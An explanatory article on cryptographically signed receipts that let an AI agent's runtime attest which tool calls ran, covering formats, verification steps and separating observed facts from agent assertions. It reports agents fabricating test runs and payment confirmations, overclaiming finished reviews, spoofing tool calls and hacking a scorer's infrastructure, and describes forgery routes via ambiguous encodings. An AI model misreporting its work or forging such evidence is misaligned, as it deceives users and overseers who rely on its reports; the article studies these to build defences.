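# Signed execution records for AI agents: how a runtime can attest what was run when the agent cannot hold the signing key

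## What does it mean for a runtime to sign what an agent did?

An AI agent is a language model that works through tools. It runs commands, edits files, searches the web and calls other companies' services, then tells a person what it did. Any programs the model writes and starts also count as part of the agent. The runtime is the software outside the agent that carries out its tool calls and returns the results, and the operator is the person or company that runs the runtime and the machines under it. A receipt is a record of one tool call that states what ran, what came back and when. A party other than the agent, usually the runtime, signs it with a cryptographic key that the agent can neither read nor use. Several projects began building such receipts between 2024 and 2026. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026), which presents one of these designs, starts from the complaint that in current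 monitoring products, the entity that writes the log is recording its own activity.

Suppose a coding agent finishes a job and writes: "I ran the test suite on this commit: 412 passed, 0 failed." (A test suite is a collection of small programs that check whether the code behaves as intended, and a commit is a saved version of the code with its own identifier.) A developer who accepts the code on the strength of that sentence has to believe five things:

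- The command ran at all.
- It ran on that commit, and not on yesterday's version or on a copy with an unsaved fix in it.
- It printed 412 passes and no failures.
- It ran recently enough for the result to still hold.
- The sentence reports all this faithfully, without leaving out, say, the thirty tests that the agent switched off first.

### One turn of an agent

A language model only produces text. It cannot start a process or open a file by itself, so its actions go through the runtime, in a loop. For the test suite, one turn looks like this:

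1. The runtime sends the model the conversation so far, with a list of the tools it may use.
2. The model writes a request in a fixed format: the name of a tool (here a command shell) and the arguments (here the command that starts the tests). Nothing has run yet.
3. The runtime reads the request, starts the command, waits, and captures whatever the command prints, along with its exit code, a number by which a program signals success or failure.
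4. The runtime adds that output to the conversation and sends it all back to the model.
5. The model writes prose for the user, or another request, in which case the loop goes round again.

Nothing in this mechanism ensures that the prose in step 5 matches the output in step 4. The model will usually copy the right number, since the number is in the text it is continuing, but the model can also write "412 passed" when the output contains 397, or when step 3 never happened. The model also writes the request, but the request is an instruction and the runtime captures the result, so the closing prose is the model's only account of the execution. It is often the only part the user sees. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) argues that as delegated tasks get more complex, supervisors cannot readily reconstruct every action and rely more and more on the system's own report to decide whether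 to accept the result.

The runtime creates the receipt between steps 3 and 4. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) proposes a design in which the runtime executes the call, signs a receipt, stores it, and then passes the output to the model with the receipt's identifier. When it signs, the runtime has both the request and the output, and the model has not yet written anything about the result.

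In many systems the tool is not part of the runtime. Agents often connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in late 2024. An MCP server is a program that lists the tools it offers, receives a tool's name and arguments from the runtime, and sends back a result. The server may run on the developer's own laptop or belong to another company, and this affects how much the runtime can attest to. If the runtime starts the tests itself, it captures the output directly, but if the tests run on a hosted service behind an MCP server, the runtime captures only a message containing "412 passed", and its signature attests only that the message arrived.

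### How often agents misreport their work

In an early documented case, Neil Chowdhury and colleagues at Transluce, a research lab, reported in April 2025 that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model claimed to have run code that it had not run. OpenAI blamed graders in training that rewarded attempts which merely looked successful. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The paper then measured how much of the problem remained in September 2026.

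Their test, OverclaimBench, gave twelve models up to five review jobs each, such as auditing the code of a billing service or vetting a set of mathematical proofs, with 20 runs per job. The researchers used the tool calls to work out which files each agent had read, counting a file as read if the agent saw even one line of it. Even so, the agent left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. It claimed a complete review in 52.8% of those incomplete runs and did not mention the gap in another 27.5%. The two rates combined ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. The combined rate was 93.6% across the GPT-5.6 models, all of which came out after OpenAI's fix for o3.

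The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file.

These rates should not be applied to ordinary work, as Smyth and colleagues warn. They tested only five scenarios, which they made demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also measured file reading, not test running, and skipping a tedious file while claiming to have read it is probably more common than inventing a test run.

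Agents do sometimes invent runs, though. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a collection of real-world incidents, includes a case very close to the 412 tests. An AI system presented win rates, profit figures and dates from backtests (trial runs of a trading strategy on historical data) and later admitted that it had never run any on the user's dataset. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent clicked a Pay button and reported a dialog confirming the payment, although no such dialog appeared in the tool output. It then created real calendar events from reservation details it had never observed.

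The belief about the commit can also be wrong in a way that is harder to notice. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) distinguishes fabrication, where no run produced the reported number, from misattribution, where a real run produced the number but the agent reports it for the wrong experiment, metric or run. A developer who searches the logs for "412 passed" will catch a fabrication but miss a misattribution, because the logs do contain that line, from a run on last week's commit.

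It is harder to tell how common this is in daily use. Among the user reports that *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorts into categories, 679 (10.3%) describe an agent that misstated what it had done. People post about what went wrong, so that figure is a share of complaints, not a measure of how often agents misreport. Smyth and colleagues also cite an analysis of 20,574 coding-agent sessions in which inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the misalignment episodes (not of all sessions).

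Newer models do better on some of these tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model in September, covers coding tasks chosen to provoke false reports of completed actions or verification. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work on these tasks four times as often as Astra. In another test, OpenAI disabled the search tool and counted how often the model failed to mention this in its final message. An appendix gives rates of 77.8% for Sol and 1.6% for Astra. The main text reports a much smaller, tenfold difference, but OpenAI revised the test between the two measurements.

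There are reasons to be cautious about the improvement. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Astra's reasoning showed signs that it took the situation for a test in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the reasoning setting, and Apollo declined to treat its low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence either way. The trend may not be steady either. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes OpenAI's finding in its later card that those two models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out obstacles they knew about when they reported their work.

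*The Agent Knew* (2026) tested whether showing agents an accurate log before they wrote would fix their reports. The agents already had the information they needed to report truthfully, and their misreports persisted when the researchers inserted the true activity log into the context. So the record has to reach the reader by some route other than the agent's prose.

### What a signature adds to a log

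Smyth and colleagues caught every overclaim in their study from ordinary transcripts, without cryptography. A plain log is enough if the developer can fetch it straight from the runtime and nobody else can write to it. A signature matters when the record has passed through a shared folder, a code-review page or another agent, and the reader cannot tell whether the agent wrote it. Forgery by agents is already a practical concern. In a 2026 cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents hacked the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face while trying to game the evaluation's scorer. They expected the scorer to read their transcripts and tried out ways of tampering with them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later found clear evidence of spoofed tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts.

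The tools against this are old and well understood. The simplest is the hash function, which turns any sequence of bytes into a short one of fixed length, 32 bytes for the widely used SHA-256. The same input always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. So a receipt can carry the hash of a long test log instead of the log, and anyone who later has the log can recompute the hash and compare. (Git, the usual system for storing versions of code, also identifies commits by hash, which is why "this commit" can mean one exact state of the files.) But a hash doesn't show who made it, and an agent can hash a test log it invented just as easily as a real one.

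A message authentication code, or MAC, uses a secret key. The runtime computes a short tag, *t* = MAC(*k*, *m*), from the key *k* and the record *m*. A verifier, meaning whoever checks the receipt, recomputes the tag with the same *k* and checks that it matches. Without *k*, an agent cannot produce a valid tag for a tool call that never happened or change a tagged record without breaking the match. Basu uses HMAC, a standard way of building a MAC out of a hash function, and reports that verification adds less than 15 milliseconds per response. Because the key is shared, anyone who can check a receipt can also forge one. That is fine when the operator is checking its own agent, but it is not much use to a customer, who would need the operator's key to check a receipt and even then could not show a third party which of the two had made it.

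Digital signatures remove that limit by using two keys. The signer keeps a private key *sk* and computes *s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*). Anyone with the matching public key *pk* can run Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*), which returns yes or no. Nobody can make signatures with the public key, so the operator can post it on a website. Figuera uses Ed25519, a common signature scheme.

A MAC and a signature both establish that somebody with the key processed exactly these bytes, but neither checks what the bytes mean. A runtime that signed any text the agent sent it would produce valid receipts for tests that never ran, so what the runtime will sign matters as well as where it keeps the key.

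### What the reader still has to trust

Security engineers use the term trusted computing base for all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for a claim to hold. For a receipt about the 412 tests, that includes the runtime, the operating system that started the command and passed back its output, the machine they run on, and whatever stores the key. If a hosted service runs the tests, it is included too. The scheme is useful because the language model should not be included, so the receipt stays true however badly the model misreports the results.

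Figuera objects to Basu's design because the operator controls the runtime, so a dishonest operator, or an intruder on the operator's machines, can make it sign anything. Figuera proposes that the outside service that received the call sign the record instead. The objection is right, but how much it matters depends on who is checking the record. A company that wants to know whether its own coding agent ran the tests has little reason to fear that it will deceive itself with a forged record, but a customer of that company might have reason to fear that the company forged one.

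An attestation is a signed statement by a component about what it observed or what software it is running. A runtime's receipt is the first kind. A valid signature on the receipt identifies the key, but doesn't show whether the program using the key was the genuine runtime or an altered copy. The second kind of attestation narrows that gap a little. Special hardware in the processor signs a hash of the software loaded on the machine, and an outsider can compare it with the hash of a published version.

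### Three questions inside "provenance"

Discussions of AI output often use the word "provenance" for all of this, and the word runs together three questions that need different evidence.

Authorship is the question of whether a particular model or person produced a text. Some cryptographers answer it for models with zero-knowledge proofs, which let a verifier confirm that a particular model produced a given output without running the model again. Basu points out that this does little to catch false claims, since a model can correctly compute a confident hallucination and the proof will still be valid. For the coding agent, such a proof would confirm that a certain model wrote "412 passed, 0 failed", which the developer never doubted.

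When a runtime signs what an agent did, it attests to which command ran, on what input, and with what result. The signature covers only events that the runtime itself handled.

A signature does not show that the recorded content is true. All 412 tests may pass on broken code because no test covers the broken part. A web search may have run exactly as recorded and returned a page full of errors, in which case the receipt is good evidence only that the search returned that page.

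A receipt from a sound runtime therefore gives the developer reason to believe that the command ran and printed 412 passes. It supports the beliefs about the commit and the time only if the runtime recorded those itself rather than copying them from the agent. The agent may still misreport the result, but the developer can check its sentence against the receipt. Basu's system does this automatically. It looks up the receipt the model cites, checks the tag, and compares the number in the prose with the number in the receipt.

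## What does a receipt for one tool call contain, and how is it checked?

A runtime that has just run the test suite could write a receipt like this one, with the hashes and the signature cut short:

```
format        receipt/1
call_id       c-7f3a91
session_id    s-0192d4
tool          shell
input_hash    5b1e...
output_hash   c40d...
executed      true
ok            true
exit_status   0
started       2026-09-14T14:02:11.480Z
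finished      2026-09-14T14:03:57.112Z
runtime       4.2.1
key_id        9c1e...
signature     71fa...
```

### What goes wrong without each field

The call identifier lets the agent cite a specific call in its prose, and it distinguishes two runs of the same command. XAIP, a proposed receipt format, has no such identifier. *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026) acknowledges that two calls with identical fields produce the same receipt, including the signature, so they can't be counted separately. This will be rare, because XAIP timestamps are normally precise to the millisecond, but it could happen when an agent starts many short calls in parallel.

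The session identifier ties the call to one job. Without it, an agent could hand in a genuine receipt from another job in which the tests passed.

Without the hash of the arguments, the receipt shows only that a shell ran something and returned "412 passed, 0 failed", which the command `echo "412 passed, 0 failed"` would also produce. The tool name matters for a similar reason, but it is weak evidence on its own because two programs, or two versions of one program, can share a name. xkumakichi lists this among XAIP's known limitations and suggests that a later version also sign a hash of the tool's version or manifest.

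The output hash ties the receipt to one particular log. Without it, anyone could attach a different log to a valid receipt. Test programs conventionally return an exit status of 0 only if everything passed, so the status can reveal a failure that isn't visible in the log. For example, a test program may print its summary and then crash during cleanup, or the agent may show only the last line of a longer output.

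The start and end times let a reader tell last week's run from today's, provided the signer's clock is accurate. They also give the run's duration. A very short duration, such as three milliseconds for 412 tests, is suspicious.

If the runtime's developers later find that version 4.2.1 cut off long outputs, they can use the version field to identify the affected receipts. The runtime has to record such values when the call happens. *CATP* (2026), a design for recording what an agent had permission to do, applies this rule to its policies. The signer copies the policy's hash from the log entry written at the time of the decision and never recomputes it from the current policy file, which someone may have edited since.

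The key identifier specifies which public key the verifier should use. *CATP* uses the SHA-256 hash of the public key as the identifier. XAIP receipts carry no key identifier, so a verifier may have to try several keys, and once an operator removes an old key from its published list, verifiers can no longer check genuine receipts signed with that key.

Other designs require more fields. In *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), every receipt must name the person on whose behalf the agent acted, the service account, the policy that allowed or denied the call, and whoever approved it. These fields matter little for a test run, but they would be the main reason to keep a receipt for a payment.

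The runtime computes the hashes and the signature as follows, where canon(...) stands for the canonical form, the one agreed byte sequence for a record, and ‖ means that two byte sequences are put end to end:

```
input_hash  = SHA-256( canon(arguments) )
output_hash = SHA-256( raw output )
m           = label ‖ canon(every field except the signature)
signature   = Sign(sk, m)
```

The label is fixed text that states what kind of thing the key is signing. *CATP* uses "catp:receipt-signature:v2". A runtime may use the same key to sign log entries or software updates, and the label prevents anyone from passing off one of those signatures as a signature on a receipt.

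### Canonical form

The signing function works on bytes, so the signer has to convert the record to bytes, and the verifier has to reproduce exactly the same bytes. JSON, the usual text format for such records, does not guarantee this. `{"ok":true,"exit_status":0}` and `{"exit_status": 0, "ok": true}` mean the same thing but have different hashes, so a genuine receipt would fail verification if a program had reordered its fields or changed its spacing after signing.

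Many designs therefore use the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS), a published set of rules that fixes the order of fields, the spacing and the way numbers are written. The signer and verifier must also agree on exactly what to hash. In xkumakichi's example, the text "hello" takes five bytes on its own and seven with JSON's quotation marks, so the two versions have different hashes.

These details are easy to get wrong. In the first three versions of the XAIP draft, the hashes in the example receipt were not the length the draft requires, and some early programs signed a field that the draft excludes from the signature. The fourth version, from July 2026, comes with test cases that programmers can run.

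A careless byte sequence can also make two different records look the same, which is worse, because a forger can use it. Suppose that a runtime records which tests the agent selected and which it switched off, and that it joins the two fields with a vertical bar before signing. Many test programs use the vertical bar in their own patterns to mean "or". Now compare two runs:

- Selected: `login`. Switched off: `billing|refunds`. Joined: `login|billing|refunds`.
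- Selected: `login|billing`. Switched off: `refunds`. Joined: `login|billing|refunds`.

The two records have identical bytes, so a signature on one is also valid for the other. An agent that switched off the billing tests could present the receipt as proof that it had run them, and no verifier could distinguish the two cases, however strong the signature scheme.

One common fix is for the signer to write the length of each field in front of it, so that the first record begins with a 5 and the second with a 13. Another is to use JCS, which encloses each value in quotation marks and puts a backslash before any quotation mark inside it, so that text from one field can't be read as part of the next.

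### Hashes of guessable values

Receipts contain hashes partly so that the operator can share them without sharing the data. The operator can show a customer that the tests ran without handing over a log full of internal file names. The XAIP draft forbids raw inputs, outputs and personal data in any signed field. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) warns that receipt logs can still retain sensitive content or identifiers that link records to each other, and calls for access control and limits on how long operators keep the logs.

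A hash hides its input only if nobody can guess the input. Suppose the test run outputs only a summary line, and an outsider knows there are 412 tests. There are only 413 possible lines, from "0 passed, 412 failed" to "412 passed, 0 failed". The outsider can hash them all on a laptop in less than a millisecond and see which one matches the hash in the receipt. The same attack works on a salary, a diagnosis or a yes-or-no answer.

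The remedy is to mix in a long random number, known as a salt. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) specifies this for experiments on marketplaces, where the guessable secret is the highest price that a buyer would accept. In place of the plain hash of a value *x*, the receipt carries

```
commitment = HMAC-SHA256( salt, label ‖ length of x ‖ x )
```

The salt is a fresh, secret 32-byte number used as the HMAC key. Someone who guesses the right price still cannot confirm the guess without also guessing the salt, and there are 2^256 possible salts. To prove the value later, the operator gives *x* and the salt to an auditor, who recomputes the commitment. The operator can't claim a different value, because finding another *x* and salt that give the same commitment would mean breaking SHA-256.

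The salt must stay out of the receipt, because an outsider who can read it still has only 413 guesses to try. *ClaimReceipt* keeps the salt in an encrypted store with the value.

With plain hashes, anyone can see that two agents ran the same command on the same input, because the hashes match. Fresh salts make this comparison impossible, and xkumakichi wants it to be possible across companies. XAIP keeps plain hashes and only warns that they don't make guessable values private. That is probably fine for a test run inside one company, but it is a poor choice for an agent that handles medical records.

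### A gap in a published receipt

NABAOS, the system that Basu describes, is a useful case because the paper prints its receipt in full. The example is an email search that found three messages. The receipt holds an identifier, the tool name, the two hashes, the number of results (3), some facts that the runtime extracted from the output (sender "Alice", subject "Deadline update"), a timestamp, a duration, and an HMAC tag:

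```
tag = HMAC-SHA256( key, id | tool_name | input_hash | output_hash | timestamp_ms )
```

The tag covers five fields, but not the result count, the extracted facts or the duration. Under the printed formula, changing the result count would therefore not invalidate the signature, although Basu writes that any change to it would.

The checks depend on the fields that the tag doesn't cover. Once the tag verifies, the verification engine compares the agent's claim with the stored count and facts. If the agent claims that it found nothing, the engine checks that the stored count is 0. If someone with write access to the stored receipts changes the count from 3 to 0, the tag still verifies and the engine confirms the false claim "There are no emails from Alice."

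How serious this gap is depends on who can write to the store. A model that can only call an email search cannot edit the receipts, but a coding agent with a shell on the machine that stores them might be able to. The gap does not affect the paper's test results, because the benchmark put errors into the agent's replies and never altered a receipt. The software may also compute the tag differently from the formula in the paper.

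A quick repair would add the missing fields to the end of the formula, with more vertical bars. But then the ambiguity of the two test selections could come back. Of the five fields in the printed formula, only the tool name varies freely in length, so nobody can move text from one field to another. The extracted facts include the subject lines of emails, and strangers write those and can type a vertical bar. The better repair is to compute the tag over the canonical form of the whole record:

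```
tag = HMAC-SHA256( key, canon(every field except the tag) )
```

The old receipts are also enough for a verifier who has the raw output. The tag covers the output's hash, and Basu describes fact extraction as deterministic. The verifier can therefore check the output against its hash, extract the count and the facts again, and ignore the stored copies.

XAIP requires the verifier to treat any field outside the signed list as unauthenticated. The format has one such field, a description of the tool, which a reader could easily mistake for signed information because it arrives in the same record as the signature.

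### Four ways a call can end

The NABAOS receipt also has no field for whether the call succeeded. An email search that failed and one that found nothing could look the same, depending on what count the runtime writes after a failure. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a program that records the difference. It runs as a separate process between the runtime and an MCP server, reads the messages between them, matches each reply to its request, and signs a receipt with two flags. The "executed" flag records whether the tool started, and the "ok" flag records whether it finished without an error.

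| What happened | executed | ok | How the program recognises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool completed | true | true | A normal result arrives |
| The tool ran and failed | true | false | The result carries MCP's error flag |
| The server rejected the call before running it | false | false | One of four standard error codes arrives, or a message about invalid arguments |
| The server crashed midway | true | false | The connection closes before any result arrives |

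Maxwell tested the program on 40 calls, ten for each row, to live servers he had set up to fail in known ways. It classified all of them correctly. If a server rejects a call with a custom error code, the program records the call as executed and failed, which is the cautious choice when deciding whether an agent may claim success.

That choice is less cautious for other claims. Suppose an agent writes, "I tried to delete the customer table, but the call failed, so nothing has changed." That is true if the call was rejected, but if the server crashed, it may have deleted the table before it could reply. The two flags are the same for a crash as for an ordinary failure, so a verifier must also read the receipt's separate error code, which is the only way to distinguish them.

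*A Building as a Repository* (2026) describes a system with a stricter rule for agents that edit architects' building models. The software does not create a receipt marking a change as saved if an error occurred and no confirmation arrived, because the outcome is unknown. If the agent sends the same request again, the software returns either the earlier receipt or a reply that the operation is still running and its result is unknown. This matters most for actions that are harmful to repeat, such as paying an invoice.

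Even the "executed: false" of a rejected call is based only on the error code the server returned. A badly written server could do part of the work before returning that code.

The receipt needs an exit status as well as the flags. If the test suite runs and 397 tests pass and 15 fail, for example, the test program has run correctly and returns exit status 1. One MCP server will report this as a normal result and another as an error. A verifier who sees only "ok: false" therefore can't tell whether the code is broken or the test program could not start, and "ok: true" doesn't mean that the tests passed.

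### AER-1 and XAIP

Receipts are useful between companies only if one company's software can read another's, and several people have proposed formats for this. AER-1, by Brennan Zambo, probably has the longest revision history, and had reached draft 26 by November 2026. According to Maxwell, whose program can read and write the format, an AER-1 receipt records the state of the execution, the arguments, the call and session identifiers, and SHA-256 hashes of the input and output. Maxwell's program accepted all 22 valid receipts in AER-1's test kit and rejected all 36 invalid ones, and Zambo's verifier accepted all 50 receipts that the program exported. Pipelock, an MCP firewall, also writes AER-1 receipts.

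XAIP differs from this in three ways that matter to a verifier.

It has no call or session identifier, so a verifier cannot tell from the receipt alone which job a call belonged to.

An XAIP receipt records the outcome as success or failure, and labels each failure "timeout", "validation" or "error". "Validation" covers both a call with bad arguments, which may never have run, and a call that ran and returned badly formed output. So unlike the "executed" flag, an XAIP receipt can't distinguish a rejected call from a failed one. The draft also defines success as meeting "the agent's success criterion", and lets the agent choose that criterion.

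The signer in XAIP is the "Agent", which the draft defines as the automated system that invokes the tool. This could be a runtime that keeps its key away from the model, or a script that the model can edit. The receipt format is the same in both cases. xkumakichi acknowledges that a malicious signer could fabricate receipts, and addresses this with a second signature from the party that delegated the task.

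When Maxwell's program converts one of its own receipts to AER-1, the converted receipt omits the signature and the log position. Both remain in the log, so a recipient who wants to know who vouched for the call needs the log entry as well as the converted receipt.

Both formats are individual Internet-Drafts, not standards. Anyone can submit such a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes most of the internet's technical standards. The IETF has not endorsed either draft, and no working group has adopted them. A draft expires after six months unless its author renews it, and the current XAIP draft expires on 3 January 2027. Figuera found in mid-2026 that the IETF's working group on signed supply-chain records had no draft for AI agents' tool calls.

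Readers of these drafts should also check what the receipts record. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) defines a receipt with the same signature scheme and canonical form as XAIP, but it records whether a policy allowed an agent to use a tool. A valid receipt of this kind for the test suite would show only that the agent had permission to run the tests, whether or not it ran them.

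### The checks in order

Suppose the developer now has the agent's sentence, the receipt and the test log. The order of the checks matters because later checks use values that earlier ones have verified.

1. **Check the format.** The verifier reads the receipt, confirms that it knows the format version, and rejects the receipt if a field is missing or has the wrong shape. XAIP requires this even if the signature is valid, since a signer can sign a malformed record by mistake.

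2. **Find the public key.** The verifier looks up the key identifier in a list that it obtained beforehand from a source it trusts. It must not accept a key that came with the receipt, because a forger can generate a key pair, sign a false receipt and enclose the matching public key. Maxwell's program takes the public key from a separate file for this reason. The list should include retired keys with the dates on which they were in use, so that old receipts remain checkable.

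3. **Check the signature.** The verifier rebuilds the canonical form from the fields exactly as they arrived, puts the label in front, and runs Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*). If the answer is no, it stops. It should not try to tidy the text first. Some storage systems replace accented letters with equivalent byte sequences, and after that an honest receipt will fail.

4. **Check that the receipt belongs here.** The session identifier must be that of the job in question, and the call identifier must not have appeared before on another receipt. The times must fall within whatever period the developer accepts.

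5. **Check the data against the hashes.** The verifier hashes the test log and compares the result with the output hash, and does the same for the command and the input hash. If the receipt uses salted commitments, it needs the salts for this. Without the log, the receipt establishes that some output existed, but not what was in it. *CATP* makes this step compulsory: a receipt counts as verified only together with the exported log, and every field that the receipt copies from the log must match it.

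6. **Read the outcome.** For "412 passed, 0 failed", the receipt has to show that the call executed, that it ended without an error and that the exit status was 0. If the error code indicates a crash, the verifier should treat the result as unknown.

7. **Compare the agent's sentence with the record.** The verifier looks for the 412 in the log that matched in step 5, or in a field that the signature covers. If the number appears only in an unsigned field, as the result count does in the printed NABAOS receipt, the verifier has to treat it as unconfirmed.

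## How can a record separate what was observed from what the agent asserted?

A signature covers every field of a receipt in the same way, whether the runtime measured the value or copied it from the agent, so the record has to label each value as observed or asserted. The signer may mark a value as observed only if it captured or computed that value itself. A value is asserted if the agent supplied it and the signer did not check it.

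Suppose a runtime's designers add a summary field to the receipt, so that people can see at a glance what each call was for, and let the agent fill it in. An agent then runs `ls`, which only lists the files in a folder, and the runtime signs this:

```
tool         shell
input_hash   e19c...
output_hash  07b4...
executed     true
exit_status  0
summary      Full test suite on commit 8e21f0: 412 passed, 0 failed
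signature    d3a8...
```

The signature verifies, the hashes are correct, and the call did run and exit with status 0. But the agent wrote the only line about tests, and the runtime signed it. For this one field, the agent used the runtime as a signing oracle (a signer that signs whatever it is given) without ever touching the key. A reader who has the arguments can hash them and discover that the command was `ls`, but a reader who relies on the summary will be deceived.

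The designers could drop the field, though it is sometimes useful to have proof of what an agent claimed at the time. A better repair is to split the record:

```
observed
  tool         shell
  input_hash   e19c...
  output_hash  07b4...
  executed     true
  exit_status  0
  commit       8e21f0
  unsaved_edits  none
asserted
  summary      Full test suite: 412 passed, 0 failed
```

For the lower group, the signature proves only that the agent supplied those words with that call. The group names must be part of the signed bytes, or anyone could move the summary into the upper group afterwards. Any page that displays the receipt must also keep the groups separate.

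The commit is in the upper group only because the runtime looked it up. If the agent passes a commit identifier as an argument, the runtime has observed that the agent named that commit, but it has observed nothing about the files. To mark the commit as observed, the runtime must use Git to check which commit is checked out in the folder and whether any file differs from it, just before it starts the tests. With any argument, the runtime observes the agent's request, but the information in the request may be false.

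A value that the runtime extracts from the output by a fixed rule, such as the 412 in a test log, also counts as observed, in the sense that the log contained it. (What such a log is worth when the agent wrote the test program is a separate problem.)

*K-Dense BYOK* (2026) applies the rule to files. It describes a research assistant that runs on the user's own computer and logs every action with the tool, inputs, time, model, and a fingerprint of each file read or written. The software does not accept a matching size and modification time as proof that a file is unchanged. It reports each file as current, stale or unverified. Other designs would do well to copy the "unverified" label, since a signer needs some way to record that it could not check a value.

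### Sentences that mix the two

Most sentences in an agent's report do more than copy a value. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) annotated 435 reports from real coding sessions and found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.2%. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the session's records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records could support. They also classified 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong after users challenged them. In 69.3% of these, the agent had overstated what its work achieved, sometimes after making real edits and passing real checks.

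One agent pushed a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". The health check had run, but its output was for an older commit, and the new version had not started. Another agent filtered a code checker's output down to the lines containing "Checked" and reported "All clean", although those lines showed only that the check had run. In both cases a receipt for the tool call would have been valid, because the agent added the unsupported claim when it summarised the result.

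*TRACER* (2026) distinguishes three ways a sentence can relate to a tool's output: quotation, compression and inference. "412 passed" is a quotation, which a program can check by comparing text. "The tests look good" is a compression, which leaves things out, and "the login bug is fixed" is an inference, which adds something and may be wrong if no test covers that bug. Checking a compression or an inference requires a judgement about meaning.

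Claims of absence need care. If an agent writes that there are no emails from Alice, the runtime can attest that a particular query on a particular mailbox returned nothing. The agent asserts that the query was adequate, but it may have misspelled her address or searched only one folder.

A claim that something never happened is harder still to support, because no single receipt is enough. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) describes experiments with planted files that a program loads by mistake in place of the intended library. In one trial, an agent reported that the planted file had never run, while an independent log showed 19 executions. A receipt for the agent's command would not have revealed this, because the command loaded the file without any further request from the agent. Refuting the claim required a log of what happened inside the command,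 and confirming such a claim would also require knowing that the log was complete.

Text from a web page is testimony because the runtime observes the address, the time and a hash of the page, but not whether the page is right. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, says that current systems often conflate five conditions when linking a source to an agent's claim: whether a citation is present, whether the source is relevant, whether it supports the claim, whether it contradicts the claim, and whether the agent left out other evidence. A receipt for the fetch does not establish any of the last four.

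### Six categories from Indian epistemology

NABAOS, Basu's system, labels each claim by how the agent could know it. Four of the labels come from Nyāya, a school of Indian philosophy whose founding text names perception, inference, comparison and testimony as sources of knowledge. Basu adds absence, which later thinkers such as Kumārila Bhaṭṭa defended as a separate source, and a sixth category for claims with no evidence.

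| Category | Example from a coding job | What the program checks |
|---|---|---|
| Perception (*pratyakṣa*) | "412 tests passed" | The cited receipt exists, its tag is valid, and its count and facts agree with the claim |
| Inference (*anumāna*) | "The login bug is probably fixed" | The premises appear in the receipt's facts |
| Comparison (*upamāna*) | "This failure resembles last month's" | The comparison is valid |
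| Testimony (*śabda*) | "The library's website recommends version 3" | The agent fetched that source |
| Absence (*abhāva*) | "A search found no tests for refunds" | The cited call returned zero results |
| Ungrounded | "This is a clean design" | Nothing, so the program flags the claim |

Basu argues for six labels because "verified" and "unverified" alone handle inferences badly. "Alice seems stressed about the project" isn't in any email, so a system with two labels has to present it as fact or reject a reasonable reading of her messages. With the inference label, the user knows it is the agent's interpretation. In Basu's medical example, the reply keeps both a blood pressure of 120/80 and the conclusion that the patient is at low cardiovascular risk, with different labels.

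The checks differ greatly in strength, however. For an inference, the program confirms only that the premises exist. If there are emails from Alice, "Alice seems stressed" passes, and "Alice is about to resign" would presumably pass too. Basu puts errors of reasoning outside the system's scope. For testimony, the program confirms that a fetch took place, but not that the page contains the statement. Basu's list of categories includes a check on comparisons, but the step-by-step protocol omits it.

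A more basic difficulty is that the agent picks the label. Labeling a claim as direct tool output is itself an assertion until the program has checked it. This hardly matters when the check is strong, as with a count, but a weak check leaves the reader relying mostly on the model to classify its own statements honestly. Basu concedes that a systematically dishonest model could label everything as direct tool output.

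*Pramāṇa* (Kadaboina, 2026) draws on the same tradition and defines four types of claim: measurement, inference, analogy and citation. Here too the agent declares the type, but the proposal is more explicit about which checks are exact. For a measurement or a citation, the verifier fetches the source record and compares it with the claim, and the same inputs always give the same answer. For an inference or an analogy, the answer depends on the program that judges it, which may be a theorem prover or another language model. One gap in the draft is that if an analogy comes without a similarity score, the verifier returns "verified" as long as its own comparison produced any score, however low. Kadaboina recommends that regulated users refuse such results.

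### Seven domains, two of them without a signer

The program Maxwell describes, epistemic-guard, categorizes each statement by the key that signed it. These categories protect the agent's long-term memory, a database that carries facts from one session to the next. If the agent writes "the deployment succeeded" there without grounds, it may treat the claim as established in every later session.

| Domain | What it holds | Can anything sign it? |
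|---|---|---|
| `USER_EXPLICIT` | Statements by the user | Yes |
| `USER_CONFIRMED` | Statements the user has confirmed | Yes |
| `TOOL_VERIFIED` | Verified tool results | Yes |
| `LISP_ASSERTION` | Not explained in the paper; Lisp is a programming language | Yes |
| `INFERRED` | Conclusions, including web claims that several sources corroborate | Yes |
| `LLM_NARRATION` | The model's own prose | No |
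| `TOOL_CONTENT_UNTRUSTED` | Untrusted text from tools and web pages | No |

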